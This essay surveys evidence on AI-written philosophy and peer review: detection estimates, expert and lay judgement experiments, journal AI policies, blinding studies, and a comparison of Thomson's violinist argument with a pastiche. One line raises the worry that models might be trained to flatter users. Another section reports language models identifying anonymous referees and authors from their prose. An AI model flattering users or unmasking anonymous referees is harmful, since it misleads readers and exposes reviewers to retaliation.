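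### How much AI-written text is already in print

Svensson points out that readers at least know how Goldstein's article came about, which is more than they know about much of what they read. In *Around 12% of philosophy published today might be AI-generated* (2026), Max Noichl of Utrecht University tried to estimate how much published philosophy contains text from a language model. He collected papers from 2021 onwards from two respected journals, *Philosophers' Imprint* and *Ergo*, and from two online archives where philosophers post their work. His sample of published papers contained 11,954 texts.

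Noichl used MELD, a free program for detecting AI-written text. Its developers trained it on texts of known origin, so that it learned patterns typical of human writing and of several families of language models. It compares each small piece of a new text with these patterns and gives it a score, and the user decides how high a score must be to count as AI-written. For each collection, Noichl set this threshold so that MELD would wrongly flag 1% of the papers from 2021 and 2022, nearly all of which are older than ChatGPT. At this threshold, MELD flagged about 12% of the published philosophy from 2026.

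The 12% includes some false alarms and leaves out any AI-written text that MELD missed. The relation between the flagged share and the true share is:

flagged share = (detection rate × true share) + (false-alarm rate × (1 − true share))

MELD's developers report that in their own tests it catches 99.7% of AI-written texts, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. If it did as well on philosophy papers, the true share would be about 11%. Noichl suspects that MELD is not quite as good as the best commercial detector, especially on text from the newest models. If MELD caught only 70%, the true share would be about 16%. Both calculations assume that the false-alarm rate has stayed at 1% since 2022, but it may have risen if philosophers who read a lot of AI-written prose have begun to write like it.

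The sample is another source of doubt. The two journals contributed only 568 papers to Noichl's whole collection, so most of the 11,954 papers since 2021 presumably came from the archives. Philosophers choose whether to post there, and those who do may use AI more or less than their colleagues. The estimate for 2026 also rests on only a fraction of the 11,954 papers.

Noichl counted any text that a language model had generated or processed. A paper written in Portuguese and translated by a model could therefore be flagged, as could an article that a model wrote in full and the philosopher left unchanged. Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026) accordingly describes the 12% as work involving "some AI assistance", which is more cautious than the wording of Noichl's title.

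The estimate doesn't measure quality, and it doesn't show whether referees find AI-written philosophy acceptable, because that depends on how much of it is submitted. If 12% of submissions also involved AI, journals would be accepting them at the same rate as the others. If 40% did, papers involving AI would be only about a fifth as likely to be accepted as the others. Nobody seems to have published the share for submissions. It may well be high at some journals, because Justin Weinberg, who edits the news site Daily Nous, reports that AI-generated submissions have flooded some of them (Weinberg (2026), in *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research*).

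### What editors and referees have noticed

Some referees believe they can recognise AI-written submissions, and a few have described them. In the comments on Daily Nous' *If You Think You're Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026), one philosopher says that such papers often contain an interesting idea that somebody ought to turn into a good paper. The philosopher adds that about half of them seem to argue that built-in limitations prevent AI from knowing things or giving testimony, and is losing patience with that thesis.

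If that impression is right, the papers fail in different ways. One with an interesting idea but a poor argument offers no insight yet, though a referee who rejected it without comment might lose something worth pursuing. The tenth paper on why AI cannot know things may have a good enough argument and still add nothing to the other nine. An editor who sees all ten can notice the repetition, which a referee who sees only one would miss. However, the impression comes from one philosopher and covers only papers that this philosopher took to be AI-written. The philosopher may have missed better AI-written papers and mistaken some human-written ones for AI work.

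Faulty references are easier to establish. The *Journal of Medical Ethics* published an article by Alexis Demas on the ethics of the Enhanced Games, a sporting event that permits performance-enhancing drugs. Ognjen Arandjelović then published a critique in *Bioethics*. Its title accuses the article of "citation fiction" and proposes that editors check the integrity of references. The Prindle Post (2026), an online ethics magazine, discusses the dispute as part of a wider worry about generative AI in academic publishing.

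As with the invented references in ACL's papers, faulty citations do not prove that AI wrote the text or that the argument is bad. A familiar objection is just as strong if an author misattributes it. But bioethicists often rely on medical facts. An argument that organisers should ban steroids because they harm athletes' hearts needs evidence of that harm, and if the cited study doesn't contain it, the premise is unsupported. A referee who knows the moral literature may be unable to tell from memory whether a medical reference is right, so the lapse is little evidence of how well the journal's referees judge moral arguments.

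Brian Earp, who edits the *Journal of Medical Ethics* and its sister journal *JME Practical Bioethics*, does not want to rule out AI-written work in advance. In a reply on Daily Nous, he says the sister journal is preparing a special issue on "Doing Ethics with AI". One of its main questions will be when, if ever, a journal should publish a worthwhile contribution that AI substantially generated. Earp thus gives the contribution priority over the credential, which *Philosophy & Public Affairs* put first.

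### Experts and the Dennett model

Researchers have also tested AI-written philosophy on readers under controlled conditions, starting well before current systems existed. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser further trained OpenAI's GPT-3 on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions, then collected four answers to each from the model, without picking out the best. They then asked people to identify Dennett's answer among the five.

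The researchers expected experts on Dennett's work to pick out his answers from the model's 80% of the time. The 25 experts managed 51%, where guessing would give 20%. On two of the ten questions, they chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's own. The 302 readers of philosophy blogs who took part did about as well as the experts. The 98 members of the public, who had to pick out the answer of a human philosopher, scored close to chance.

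Guessers would be wrong 80% of the time. The experts' 51% accuracy left them wrong 49% of the time, so their knowledge eliminated about 39% of the errors that guessing would produce. That ability is real, but an editor could not rely on it to identify the author of a particular answer.

*From Text to Discovery* (2026), a review of how researchers use language models, overstates results of this kind when it treats them as evidence that the models convincingly replicate philosophical reasoning, at least for non-specialists. The experiment measured resemblance to one philosopher. The experts had to say which answer was Dennett's, and they could do that by remembering his opinions or favourite examples, without asking whether any of the answers were correct. If the model had produced a better argument than Dennett's, an expert who noticed would have had a reason to decide that it wasn't his.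 A system could do perfectly on this test by producing only pastiche of Dennett, and the researchers had trained theirs to do something close to that.

The study also used short answers from GPT-3, which is several generations behind the models philosophers use now. There is no reason to expect 51% today. The figure could have moved either way, since newer models are better imitators but readers have had years to learn what AI-written prose sounds like.

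### Lay readers and moral advice

In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Danica Dillion and colleagues compared moral advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes The Ethicist, an advice column in the *New York Times*. They had GPT-4o write advice on 50 dilemmas from the column, then asked 900 Americans to rate both sets of advice. On average, the raters found GPT-4o's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

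This result about persuasion is striking because readers judging the text preferred a language model's answers to those of Appiah, a distinguished moral philosopher. But Appiah was writing a newspaper column, with a voice and limited space, and was not trying to convince other philosophers of anything new. The readers' ratings of correctness also need careful interpretation, because when two answers recommend the same thing, the one that acknowledges everyone's feelings more fully may seem more correct without giving a better reason.

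An earlier experiment by Eyal Aharoni and colleagues, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), suggests that lay readers can recognise moral reasoning as AI-written even when they prefer it. In the experiment, 299 American adults rated pairs of short moral evaluations, one by a person and one by GPT-4, without being told that AI was involved. They rated GPT-4's higher on almost every measure. When they were then asked which ones a computer had written, they did better than chance. Aharoni and colleagues suspect that participants recognised the AI's answers by their superior quality. So a reader who identifies AI-written text may not have found anything wrong with it.

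Neither experiment could detect insight, which depends on what informed readers already know. A member of the public who reads that the dead cannot release anyone from a promise may find the thought new and illuminating, while a specialist on promising has probably known it for decades. The public's judgment is good evidence of what helps the public, and someone choosing a source of everyday moral advice might reasonably care more about that. But it can't replace the specialist's judgment of whether an argument adds anything to moral philosophy.

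### Philosophers who changed their standards

Weinberg (2026), in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*, describes a study in which Yibo Meng of Tsinghua University and three colleagues followed 16 philosophy scholars for three years. The participants assessed philosophical answers without knowing their source, rated their own familiarity with generative AI, and gave interviews about whether it could take part in philosophical discussion.

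The participants at first resisted the technology, which they did not know. As they became familiar with it, they increasingly acknowledged its formal competence and came to accept it as a useful tool, but they also became stricter about what they would call genuinely philosophical thinking. By the end, they doubted on principle that it could think philosophically.

There are two different explanations for this. The philosophers may have learned from reading more answers. A reader may be impressed by one well-organised answer with a thesis, two objections and a measured conclusion, but after fifty of them may realise that an answer can be well organised without any thinking behind it. Referees need to learn the same thing about competent pastiche. Or the philosophers may have been protecting a conclusion. If they were sure that machines cannot do philosophy, they would conclude from each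 new thing a machine did only that it had never been the essential part of philosophy.

Interviews cannot easily separate these explanations, because people who are changing their standards to exclude AI will sincerely report that they have become better judges. A better test would have the participants rate the same mixed set of human and AI answers every year without learning the sources. If they had become better at spotting pastiche, they would mark down shallow answers by people as well as by machines. If they had only become more opposed to AI, their blinded ratings would stay much the same while the opinions they gave in interviews changed. Sixteen people would be too few for a precise answer, but a larger version would be cheap to run.

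*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) tests language models as readers of philosophy rather than writers. It had models rate philosophical arguments and scored each model on how badly its ranking of pairs of arguments departed from that of a human expert, Emery Cooper. Newer models generally came closer to Cooper than older ones, with GPT-5 ahead of GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 ahead of Claude Opus 3, and a company's larger models generally came closer than its smaller ones. These results did not support the authors' worry that companies might be making newer models worse at judging arguments, for instance by training them to please users or to avoid questioning widely accepted ideas.

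Because this ranking used Cooper's ratings as the standard, a model would lose points for disagreeing with her even where she was wrong. Without a second expert's ratings of the same arguments, which would show how much two philosophers differ, it is hard to know how closely a good judge should match Cooper. The trend still matters for refereeing, because a model that can predict which arguments an expert will rate highly can also use those predictions to choose among its own drafts. Referees would then see only the essays the model expected them to rate highly, and flaws that both the model and the referees tend to miss would be especially likely to get through.

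### The AI Philosophy Competition

The results of the *AI Philosophy Competition*, judged by a larger panel of philosophers, are due at the end of January 2027. The philosophers Elliott Thornley and Zachary Goodsell organised it to gauge AI's philosophical abilities in a way that other philosophers can see for themselves. Entrants could submit up to three original essays on any philosophical topic by 31 October 2026. AI had to generate most of each essay, though people could give some guidance, and entrants had to explain in a methodology report how they had produced it. The three best essays will win $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000, and the judges can share out another $5,000 for creative methods.

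They initially named 12 judges and promised more. Among them are David Chalmers, best known for his work on consciousness, and Hilary Greaves, Jake Nebel and Christian Tarsney, who have all written extensively on ethics. Most of the others specialize in language, logic, knowledge or metaphysics. They can tell whether an argument in ethics is valid, but judging whether it is new requires knowing the ethics literature. The result for an essay on promises could therefore depend heavily on which judges read it.

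Fully autonomous AI agents could enter if a human "custodian" gave a real name and email address and handled any correspondence. The custodian does not count as the essay's author. Weinberg (2026) reports in *A Request from an AI* that an agent calling itself Clips emailed him about this rule. Clips had produced an essay of about 2,300 words and was trying to enter it, but was having trouble with the custodian requirement. Such an essay would be much better evidence of what AI can do alone than Goldstein's article, provided nobody had secretly helped.

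The competition will be most useful for finding out how good the best AI-written philosophy is. Entrants could produce as many drafts as they liked before choosing three. If only one draft in 100 contains an insight, an entrant who can recognise it has an 87% chance of finding at least one among 200 drafts. A system that nearly always writes pastiche could therefore still produce a superb winning essay, and some of the credit would belong to the person who picked it out. The methodology reports should help here if entrants say honestly how many drafts they threw away.

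The judges know that every entry is mainly AI-written, so the competition cannot show whether they would have reached the same verdicts without knowing that AI was involved. It also has no human-written essays for comparison. First prize will go to the entry the judges like best, which could be good philosophy or only the best of a weak field. The judges' written comments may therefore be more informative than their ranking, particularly if a judge says that an essay changed their mind or gave them a reason they had not considered.

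Philosophy editors will have the results two months before they meet to discuss AI. The Marc Sanders Foundation, which supports academic philosophy, is holding a conference in New York on 3 and 4 April 2027, which it hopes will lead to a coordinated response to AI in publishing and refereeing. Weinberg reports that the editors-in-chief of *Ethics*, *Ergo* and *Philosophy & Public Affairs* have confirmed they will attend.

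### Experts, blinding and quality

A test that bears directly on refereeing would need expert readers to judge the quality of a text without knowing its source. Most of the existing evidence lacks at least one of these three features.

| Case | Who judged | What they knew about the source | What they judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Dennett experiment | 25 experts, 302 blog readers and 98 members of the public | That one answer in five was human, but not which | Resemblance to Dennett or to a human philosopher |
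| Dillion and colleagues | 900 members of the public | Not which advice was AI-written | Quality of advice |
| Aharoni and colleagues | 299 members of the public | Nothing until they had rated the texts | Quality, then source |
| Meng and colleagues | 16 philosophy scholars | Nothing, for the answers they assessed | Quality of answers, and AI's abilities in general |
| *Philosophy & Public Affairs* | The journal | That Claude had written most of the article | Whether to publish it |
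| AI Philosophy Competition | At least 12 philosophers | That every essay is mainly AI-written | Quality of essays |

Only Meng and colleagues combined all three, but the 16 people in their study assessed answers, not whole papers. A journal referee has to decide whether a long argument holds together and whether anyone has made it before. Goldstein's article and the competition entries are long enough to raise those questions, but their judges knew, or will know, that AI wrote them.

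## What blinding hides and whether it still works

Editors began hiding authors' names from referees long before AI could write papers, to keep an author's reputation from influencing the review. According to *The changing forms and expectations of peer review*, sociologists were discussing the idea in the 1950s. The *American Sociological Review* was the first journal to require it, and had authors put their names on a detachable cover page. The practice spread to other social sciences and the humanities, but less so to the natural sciences. *Emerging trends in peer review* looked at 56 journals and other outlets with some form of review, and 40 of them showed referees the authors' names. Journals hide referees' names from authors so that a junior philosopher can criticise a senior one without fear of retaliation.

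Blinding an essay by Claude would hide both the name on the submission and the fact that an AI wrote it. Researchers have studied the effect of names fairly well, though not in philosophy. They know much less about how learning that a paper is AI-written changes referees' verdicts.

### What a name does to a verdict

In *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) describe an experiment at a computer science conference on web search and data mining. They randomly divided the referees into two groups and showed only one group the authors' names and affiliations. Nearly all of the 500 papers had two referees from each group. Tomkins and colleagues used the blinded referees' scores as a measure of each paper's quality, then checked whether the other referees favoured certain authors more than that quality would predict.

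Seeing authors' names affected referees' scores. The odds of a favourable score were 1.63 times as high if a paper had a famous author, 1.58 times as high if it had an author from a top university, and 2.10 times as high if it had one from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo! or Facebook. For a paper that would otherwise have a 30% chance of a favourable score, that raises the chance to about 41%, 40% and 47% respectively. Referees who could see names also bid to review 22% fewer papers and were more likely to bid for papers from top universities and companies.

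The finding is less secure than it looks. *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* (2019) shows that the statistical test behind it can report a nonexistent bias at least half of the time, because the scores of two blinded referees are a poor measure of quality. At this conference, those scores correlated at only 0.38. If famous authors do write better papers, the two scores will miss some of the difference. Referees who can see the names may then appear to favour famous authors when they are only responding to better work.

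In *Nobel and novice* (2022), Huber, Inoua and colleagues avoided this problem by sending every referee the same paper. Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002, had written it with Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university. The editor of a finance journal invited more than 3,300 people to review it. The main comparison covers 313 referees whose invitations named no author. Each then received the manuscript with Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name on it.

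| Name on the manuscript | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Smith, the laureate | 22.6% | 58.8% |
| None | 48.2% | 23.6% |
| Inoua, the novice | 65.4% | 9.9% |

Seeing Smith's name also led referees to rate the paper's information as newer and its conclusions as better supported by the data. These are judgements about the content, and a philosophy referee looking for insight has to make similar ones. The experiment does not show which group of referees was right about the paper, and if it was good, seeing Smith's name kept some of them from underrating it.

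The experiment used one paper and an extreme contrast between authors, so ordinary differences in reputation probably matter less. In *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, 4,147 scientists from six disciplines rated abstracts with different countries and universities attached, and the effects were small or uncertain. Huber and colleagues also found that referees who accepted an invitation naming Inoua were milder than those who learned the name later. This offset part of the novice's disadvantage, and the remaining difference from fully anonymous review could have been due to chance.

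Blinding seems to make verdicts fairer by removing the influence of authors' names, but it doesn't seem to make referees read more carefully. ICLR began hiding authors' names in 2018. *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?* (2021) analysed 5,027 submissions and found that the most prestigious authors' scores fell after the change. The papers that ICLR rejected while names were visible were also cited more than those it rejected afterwards, which suggests that blinded referees were better at recognising weak papers. But this compares different years, and citations measure attention more than quality. In the *BMJ* trial with planted errors, referees who did not know the authors' names found no more weaknesses than those who did.

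### Should a referee know that AI wrote the paper?

An author's name can mislead a referee, but it can also be evidence. In July 2026 Eric Schwitzgebel, one of the philosophers behind the Dennett experiment, used this point to argue that philosophy journals should reject AI-written submissions. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* quotes his argument at length.

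Schwitzgebel accepts that a sound argument is sound whoever produced it. But nobody has the time or expertise to evaluate every argument on its merits, so people need what he calls "evidence about evidence", or signs that an argument is worth their attention. A journal's approval is one such sign, and expert human authorship is another. He believes that human experts think better than language models and that their choice of words reflects sensitivities they may not know they have. If so, knowing that an expert wrote a text is a reason to take it more seriously than if a model had written the same words.

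Schwitzgebel thinks that much of the essay's value would be lost if the expert let a model write it and then approved it. A reader easily accepts a word that is only roughly right, whereas a writer has to search for the word. Experts who cannot list everything that guides their phrasing also cannot check a model's phrasing against that list. He does not oppose every use of language models in philosophical writing.

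In *Publishing Robots*, Eva, Hadsell and Huitt reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They imagine a referee who is about to recommend accepting a superb article, one with a unique and compelling solution to a real problem, and then learns that an AI wrote all of it. They say the recommendation should not change, because the main purpose of a philosophy journal is to spread excellent philosophy.

They support this with the case of Bob, who wakes up to find that he has written an excellent paper in his sleep. They expect that most people would want a journal to publish it. If Bob built a career on such papers, hiring committees might overestimate his waking abilities, but Eva and colleagues regard that as the committees' problem. When editors judge a student's excellent paper, they don't consider whether publishing it would advance the student's career. To prevent a flood of submissions, they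 propose that at least one person check and vouch for each AI-written paper, and that journals limit how many they consider. For example, each philosopher might be allowed to sponsor only one such paper a year.

In a reply to Schwitzgebel on Daily Nous, the philosopher Dale E. Miller also supported publication. He wrote that human authorship is useful evidence about an unknown paper found online, but that publication in *Ethics* is such strong evidence that it hardly matters who wrote the paper. A commenter signing as "Grumpy Logician" objected that even top journals publish papers of very uneven quality, and that the author's judgement still counts for something because the author has usually thought about the subject far more than the referees. Miller agreed about philosophers whose work he respects, but doubted that an unknown human author should make much difference.

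Miller's reply is persuasive for readers but doesn't help a referee. Acceptance by *Ethics* is evidence only because a referee examined the paper first.

Schwitzgebel's argument also applies better to readers than to referees, since it is mostly about what deserves attention, and a referee has already agreed to read the paper closely. It applies more directly to the editor, who has little time and must decide which of many submissions to send out for review. But *Ergo* hides the author from this editor too, so a journal would have to give up some of its blinding to use authorship as a guide.

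Who or what wrote a paper can still matter to a referee deciding how far to trust it. Eva and colleagues stipulate that the paper is excellent, but a real referee knows only that it seems excellent, and competent pastiche can seem excellent too. A referee who learns that Claude wrote the essay on promises therefore has a reason to reread it. They might look up the references, search for an earlier version of the argument, and check whether they charitably supplied a missing premise themselves. Levy's account of charitable reading raises this last risk. If the essay holds up under these checks, Eva and colleagues are right that the recommendation should stand.

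Journals may also have reason to keep even useful information from referees. Suppose a referee accepts a paper partly because Vernon Smith wrote it. A reader who then trusts the paper both because Smith wrote it and because a journal accepted it has counted Smith's reputation twice. Similarly, if referees mark an essay down because AI wrote it, readers who see both the rejection and the AI's name may count the same fact against it twice. If referees judged the text alone, and the journal published their verdict with an account of how the text was produced, readers could weigh the two separately. But a blinded referee may not know when to make the extra checks, unless the journal asks for them on every paper.

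### Suspicious referees and journals' rules

In practice, referees often guess at a paper's authorship. An associate professor told Daily Nous that, while refereeing a paper for a good general philosophy journal, they became completely convinced within 20 minutes that AI had written most or all of it. The editor was not convinced, so the professor rejected the paper and wrote brief comments for an author who the professor thought might not exist. Weinberg advises referees in this position to stop reading, since suspicion may bias their assessment, to send the editor a few suspicious passages, and to remember that they may be wrong.

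Kenny Easwaran, a philosopher and journal editor, said in the comments that of the dozen or so papers he had suspected of being AI-written, only one seemed promising enough to send to a referee. Another philosopher, Daniel Greco, had never read a suspected AI paper he thought was good. The ones he noticed went on for pages without saying much, so he could recommend rejection without mentioning AI. Both men are open to publishing good AI-written philosophy, which makes their reports more credible. But a good AI-written paper would be less likely to arouse suspicion, so neither can know how many he has missed.

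Journals have responded with rules about disclosure. The policy of *Ethics*, which Daily Nous reproduces, requires authors to say which AI tools generated any content they use, and how. Under the policy, presenting an AI's sentences or objections as one's own is plagiarism. An author who learned of an objection from ChatGPT should say so in a note, and may also need to find the person who first made it. The editors value an author's own insights more than insights from elsewhere, so other things being equal they may consider AI-generated content less publishable. Eva and colleagues would object that this counts an idea's origin against a paper even when the quality is the same.

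BJPS's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) by Contributors, Referees, and Editors* (2026) is stricter. The journal may desk-reject a paper if AI generated its arguments, examples or summaries of other work, and rejection is more likely the more the author relied on AI. The editors see philosophy as something persons do for other persons, with the aim of understanding and not merely of producing truths. Authors must declare all use of AI in an anonymized statement that goes to editors and referees. Referees are therefore told how AI was used but not who the author is, which is almost the reverse of what a blinded test of AI-written philosophy would need.

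The rule depends on authors' honesty. *BJPS* forbids editors and referees to put manuscripts through any AI, including the detection program Pangram, because submissions are confidential. An author who admits that Claude supplied the main argument risks desk rejection, while one who doesn't disclose it gets an ordinary blinded review, though the journal may retract the paper if it finds out later. Eli Alshanetsky, another commenter on Daily Nous, argues that requiring human authorship without a public way to verify it leaves journals relying on pledges and "subjective sniff tests". Authors would then need either a trusted name or a style that referees recognise as human, and either would make refereeing less anonymous.

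Schuklenk has edited *Bioethics* for 25 years and now receives two or three full-length manuscripts a week from some individual authors. In *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship*, he argues that blinded journals have already decided that an author's identity is irrelevant to a paper's merits, so they should judge the work and leave questions of credit to hiring committees and funders. He would require only a guarantor, a named person who vouches for the claims and sources and faces professional consequences if they are false. This makes somebody responsible for invented references, but nobody can vouch for a moral argument's insight in the same way.

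The social scientist Kevin Munger agrees that editors should reject bad AI-written papers for being bad, but he worries much more about authorship. In *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They're Bad* (2026), he recalls three recent requests to review papers that he was sure were largely AI-written. All three journals required authors to disclose their use of AI, but none of them had fully done so, and none of the editors would act on his complaint. He thinks it plausible that journals should run every article through the AI detector Pangram and then decide what score to tolerate.

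Failing that, Munger wants editors to desk-reject papers whose prose is not good enough, since he guesses that finding and using referees takes about 20 times as long as a desk rejection. This would save a lot of labour, but it is a much weaker test of insight because it would reject good arguments in tiresome prose and let elegant pastiche through.

### Models that can name the author

Schuklenk's case rests partly on his claim that AI detectors are unreliable and that light editing defeats them. The claim that they are unreliable is out of date for unedited text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, tested Pangram and several general-purpose language models on more than 36,000 documents. Pangram and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of the fully AI-generated texts. Of 9,687 English texts written by people, Pangram wrongly flagged none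 and Carbon flagged one. But The Decoder reports that detectors do much worse when a model has samples of an author's writing to imitate. Schuklenk is therefore right about authors who take some trouble to hide their use of AI, but not about those who submit a chatbot's essay unedited.

Desai and colleagues also asked the models who had come up with a text's ideas. This matters when a philosopher takes an argument from Claude and writes it up themselves. On a small set of stories that people had written in their own words from a model's ideas, Claude Fable 5.2 identified the ideas as AI-generated 98% of the time, but Gemini 4 Argon only 30%. These figures may not hold for philosophy, because a moral argument may contain fewer clues than a plot.

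The models could also often name human authors. Desai and colleagues gave each model a single text, with no web access, writing samples or list of candidates, and asked who wrote it. Fable 5.2 named the right referee for 55% of 15,136 unpublished reviews, which 3,342 referees had written for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. It also named the right referee for 56% of 398 private reviews that six volunteers had written for other conferences in the field. Neither set of reviews had ever appeared with the referees' names, so the model must have recognised the referees from their other writing rather than memorised the answers.

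This makes a referee's anonymity much weaker against authors who want to know who rejected them. The model's stated confidence also helps them judge when to believe it. On recently published texts, Fable 5.2 was right 87% of the time when its stated confidence was 25% or more. But the risk is very uneven. Among the ICML referees, the model named the writer of 76% of the reviews by people it rated as most familiar, and none of the reviews by people unfamiliar to it. Junior referees, who have most to fear from retaliation, are therefore often the hardest to identify at present. This may not last, because each new model recognises more people, and a junior philosopher who posts a lot online may already be recognisable.

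Blinding also hides authors less well now that language models can often identify them from their papers. Fable 5.2 named at least one author of 46% of a set of new papers on language processing, excluding those Pangram labelled as AI-written. To find out how much the topic alone revealed, Desai and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5.5 on 34 papers. It named an author of 12% of them from five keywords, 53% from the title and abstract, and 76% from the full text. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (Gloire and Mitra, 2026) likewise reports that models could narrow five expert candidates down to a few likely authors from titles and abstracts, more efficiently than people could. Removing names and metadata, as *Ergo* requires, still leaves a researcher's characteristic way of framing a problem. Philosophy papers may be somewhat safer because they usually have only one author, and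 a model gets credit for naming any co-author.

Referees could already get around blinding. The American Economic Association stopped blinding authors years ago, partly because referees could identify them with a search engine. A commenter on Weinberg's *What the End of Anonymous Writing Means for Academia* (2026) points out that philosophers present their papers at conferences and post drafts online, so blinding already relies partly on an honour system in which most referees could find the author's name but choose not to look.

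Blinding can still achieve much of its purpose even if it relies on trusting referees not to look up the author. Huber's referees saw Smith's name on the manuscript without looking for it, and it changed their verdicts. Leaving the name off still protects an author from a referee who would rather not know it, though not from one determined to find out.

Relying on referees' honour is less effective at hiding AI authorship, because a referee who never searches for the author's name will still notice the prose. A referee can read the essay on promises and think it sounds like Claude without breaking any rule. Their verdict may then reflect what they think of AI-written philosophy, and the editor will have no way to tell how much.

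Disguising a writer's style protects anonymity only partly and can break journal rules on AI use. When Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon paraphrase the volunteers' private reviews, the share that Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 each attributed to the right person fell from about 41% to about 15%. But paraphrasing this way makes a text partly AI-written, and *BJPS* may desk-reject an author's paper for that. The models named the right referee for only 1–4% of the public reviews that Pangram labelled as AI-generated, so the surest way for a referee to stay anonymous is to let an AI write the report, but both *Ethics* and *BJPS* forbid this.

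## Whether a referee could tell moral insight from competent pastiche

Even if blinding works perfectly, a referee still has to decide whether an essay gives informed readers a good reason they did not already have, or only reads as if it does. Comparing a famous argument with an imitation of it shows which of the usual criteria help referees make that decision.

### The violinist and the plasma donor

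In 1971 the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson published *A Defense of Abortion* in the first issue of *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, the journal that printed Goldstein and Claude's article 55 years later. Much of the debate at the time was about whether a fetus is a person. Thomson granted, for the sake of argument, that it is. She asked readers to imagine waking up beside a famous unconscious violinist with a fatal kidney disease. Only you have the right blood type to help him, so the Society of Music Lovers has kidnapped you and connected his bloodstream to yours. He will recover in nine months, but if you unplug yourself now he will die.

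Thomson expected readers to agree that you may unplug yourself, although staying would be very kind. Yet the violinist is certainly a person with a right to life, so that right does not seem to include a right to use someone else's body. Anyone who wants to show that abortion is wrong therefore has to do more than prove that the fetus is a person. Philosophers still argue about how much of the abortion debate this settles, but it is an insight either way, because it gave readers on both sides a good reason to doubt an inference that many of them had taken for granted.

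Suppose an AI system writes an essay about a woman who has donated plasma every two weeks for years. A cellist with a rare disease needs antibodies that only her plasma contains. The essay grants that the cellist has a right to life, argues that this does not give him a right to her plasma, and concludes that she may stop donating. It distinguishes a strong sense of "dependence" from a weak one and answers five objections. Every sentence may be true, but the essay is competent pastiche because specialists have known its only real argument since 1971.

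The essay is pastiche, but not because it borrows Thomson's structure. Its donor volunteered, unlike Thomson's kidnap victim, and the cellist may have turned down another treatment because he was counting on her. An essay that worked out whether his reliance gives him a claim on her body, and found something specialists had overlooked, would be insightful even if it copied Thomson's structure exactly.

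### What the usual criteria pick up

Suppose that a referee had received Thomson's essay in 1970 without her name on it, and that another referee receives the plasma essay today.

| Criterion | Violinist essay in 1970 | Plasma essay today | Which essay it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Very clear | Very clear | Neither |
| Command of the literature | A handful of footnotes | Dozens of accurate references | The pastiche |
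| New topic | No, abortion was a familiar subject | Perhaps the first essay on it | The pastiche |
| New reason | Yes | No | The insight |
| Replies to objections | Several, some of them still disputed | All the standard ones | Neither, or the pastiche |

Originality is the only criterion that favours the insight, and only if the referee asks whether the reason is new. A referee who asks instead whether anyone has written about plasma donors before will get the wrong answer. Judging whether the reason is new also takes much more knowledge, since the referee has to recognise Thomson's reason in its new setting. That is easy with an argument as famous as hers, but it would be much harder if the essay had borrowed from a forgotten article from 1983.

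How well a paper answers objections is a misleading sign of insight, because a new argument attracts new objections, which nobody yet knows how to answer. The referee in 1970 might have complained that the violinist case covers only pregnancies resulting from rape, since the person attached to the violinist was kidnapped. They might also have said that a mother has special duties to her child, or that unplugging a patient differs from killing one. These objections are serious, and philosophers still discuss them. The plasma essay can answer objections more neatly because other people have worked on the replies for half a century.

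A referee would do better to ask what a well-informed reader would have to do differently after reading the essay. After 1971, anyone arguing directly from the fetus's right to life to the wrongness of abortion had to add a premise or answer Thomson. Nobody has to change an argument because of the plasma essay. But a bad argument can also force people to reply, so the referee still has to judge whether the new reason is a good one.

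### A sceptical argument about acceptance

These difficulties suggest a general argument against relying on blinded referees to find insight:

1. A blinded referee has only the text to go on.
2. An author can produce the features that referees reward without having any insight.
3. In moral philosophy, no later test corrects a referee's mistaken verdict.
4. So a referee's acceptance is weak evidence that an essay contains an insight.

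The argument is strong, but each of its three premises overstates the problem a little.

### What a referee can check on the page

A referee can tell from the text alone whether a conclusion follows from its premises and whether a premise is missing. Thomson attacked the argument that every person has a right to life and the fetus is a person, so abortion is wrong. That conclusion doesn't follow without a further premise, such as that nobody may end a person's life by withdrawing the use of their own body. A referee could find this gap without knowing anything about the author. Thomson's violinist example gives a reason to doubt the missing premise.

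Software can help with this kind of checking. Clay (2026), in *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us*, describes Pensatura, a system he and Caleb Ontiveros are developing. It records each argument's premises along with a separate claim about how they support the conclusion, so a critic can attack that claim directly. It checks formalised arguments with Lean, a program mathematicians use to verify proofs. It also keeps improvements to an argument separate from what its author argued, which would help a charitable referee who might otherwise supply a missing premise and credit the essay for it. Pensatura is a working prototype and so far handles only philosophical questions about AI research.

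Checking the logic catches pastiche whose central step fails, but not the plasma essay, whose argument is valid and may well be sound. Lean would accept that essay as readily as Thomson's. It would also accept a valid argument with a false moral premise, because it checks only whether the conclusion follows from the premises.

To find out whether a reason is new, a referee has to look beyond the text, and a blinded referee can still do this by drawing on memory and searching the literature. Blinding does remove evidence about the author, such as whether a system's earlier essays stood up to scrutiny. The referee then has only the text, but a well-read referee can learn much more from it than a poorly read one.

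### How easy the features are to imitate

Noichl reported in *The purpose of philosophical AI will be: To orient ourselves in thinking* that the AI models he tried in 2024 struggled to apply argument schemes to unfamiliar cases and to keep a long argument consistent. When he had several of them debate one another, they mostly repeated commonplaces. These tests were informal, and he added in a footnote that a much better reasoning model had come out a few weeks after he finished writing.

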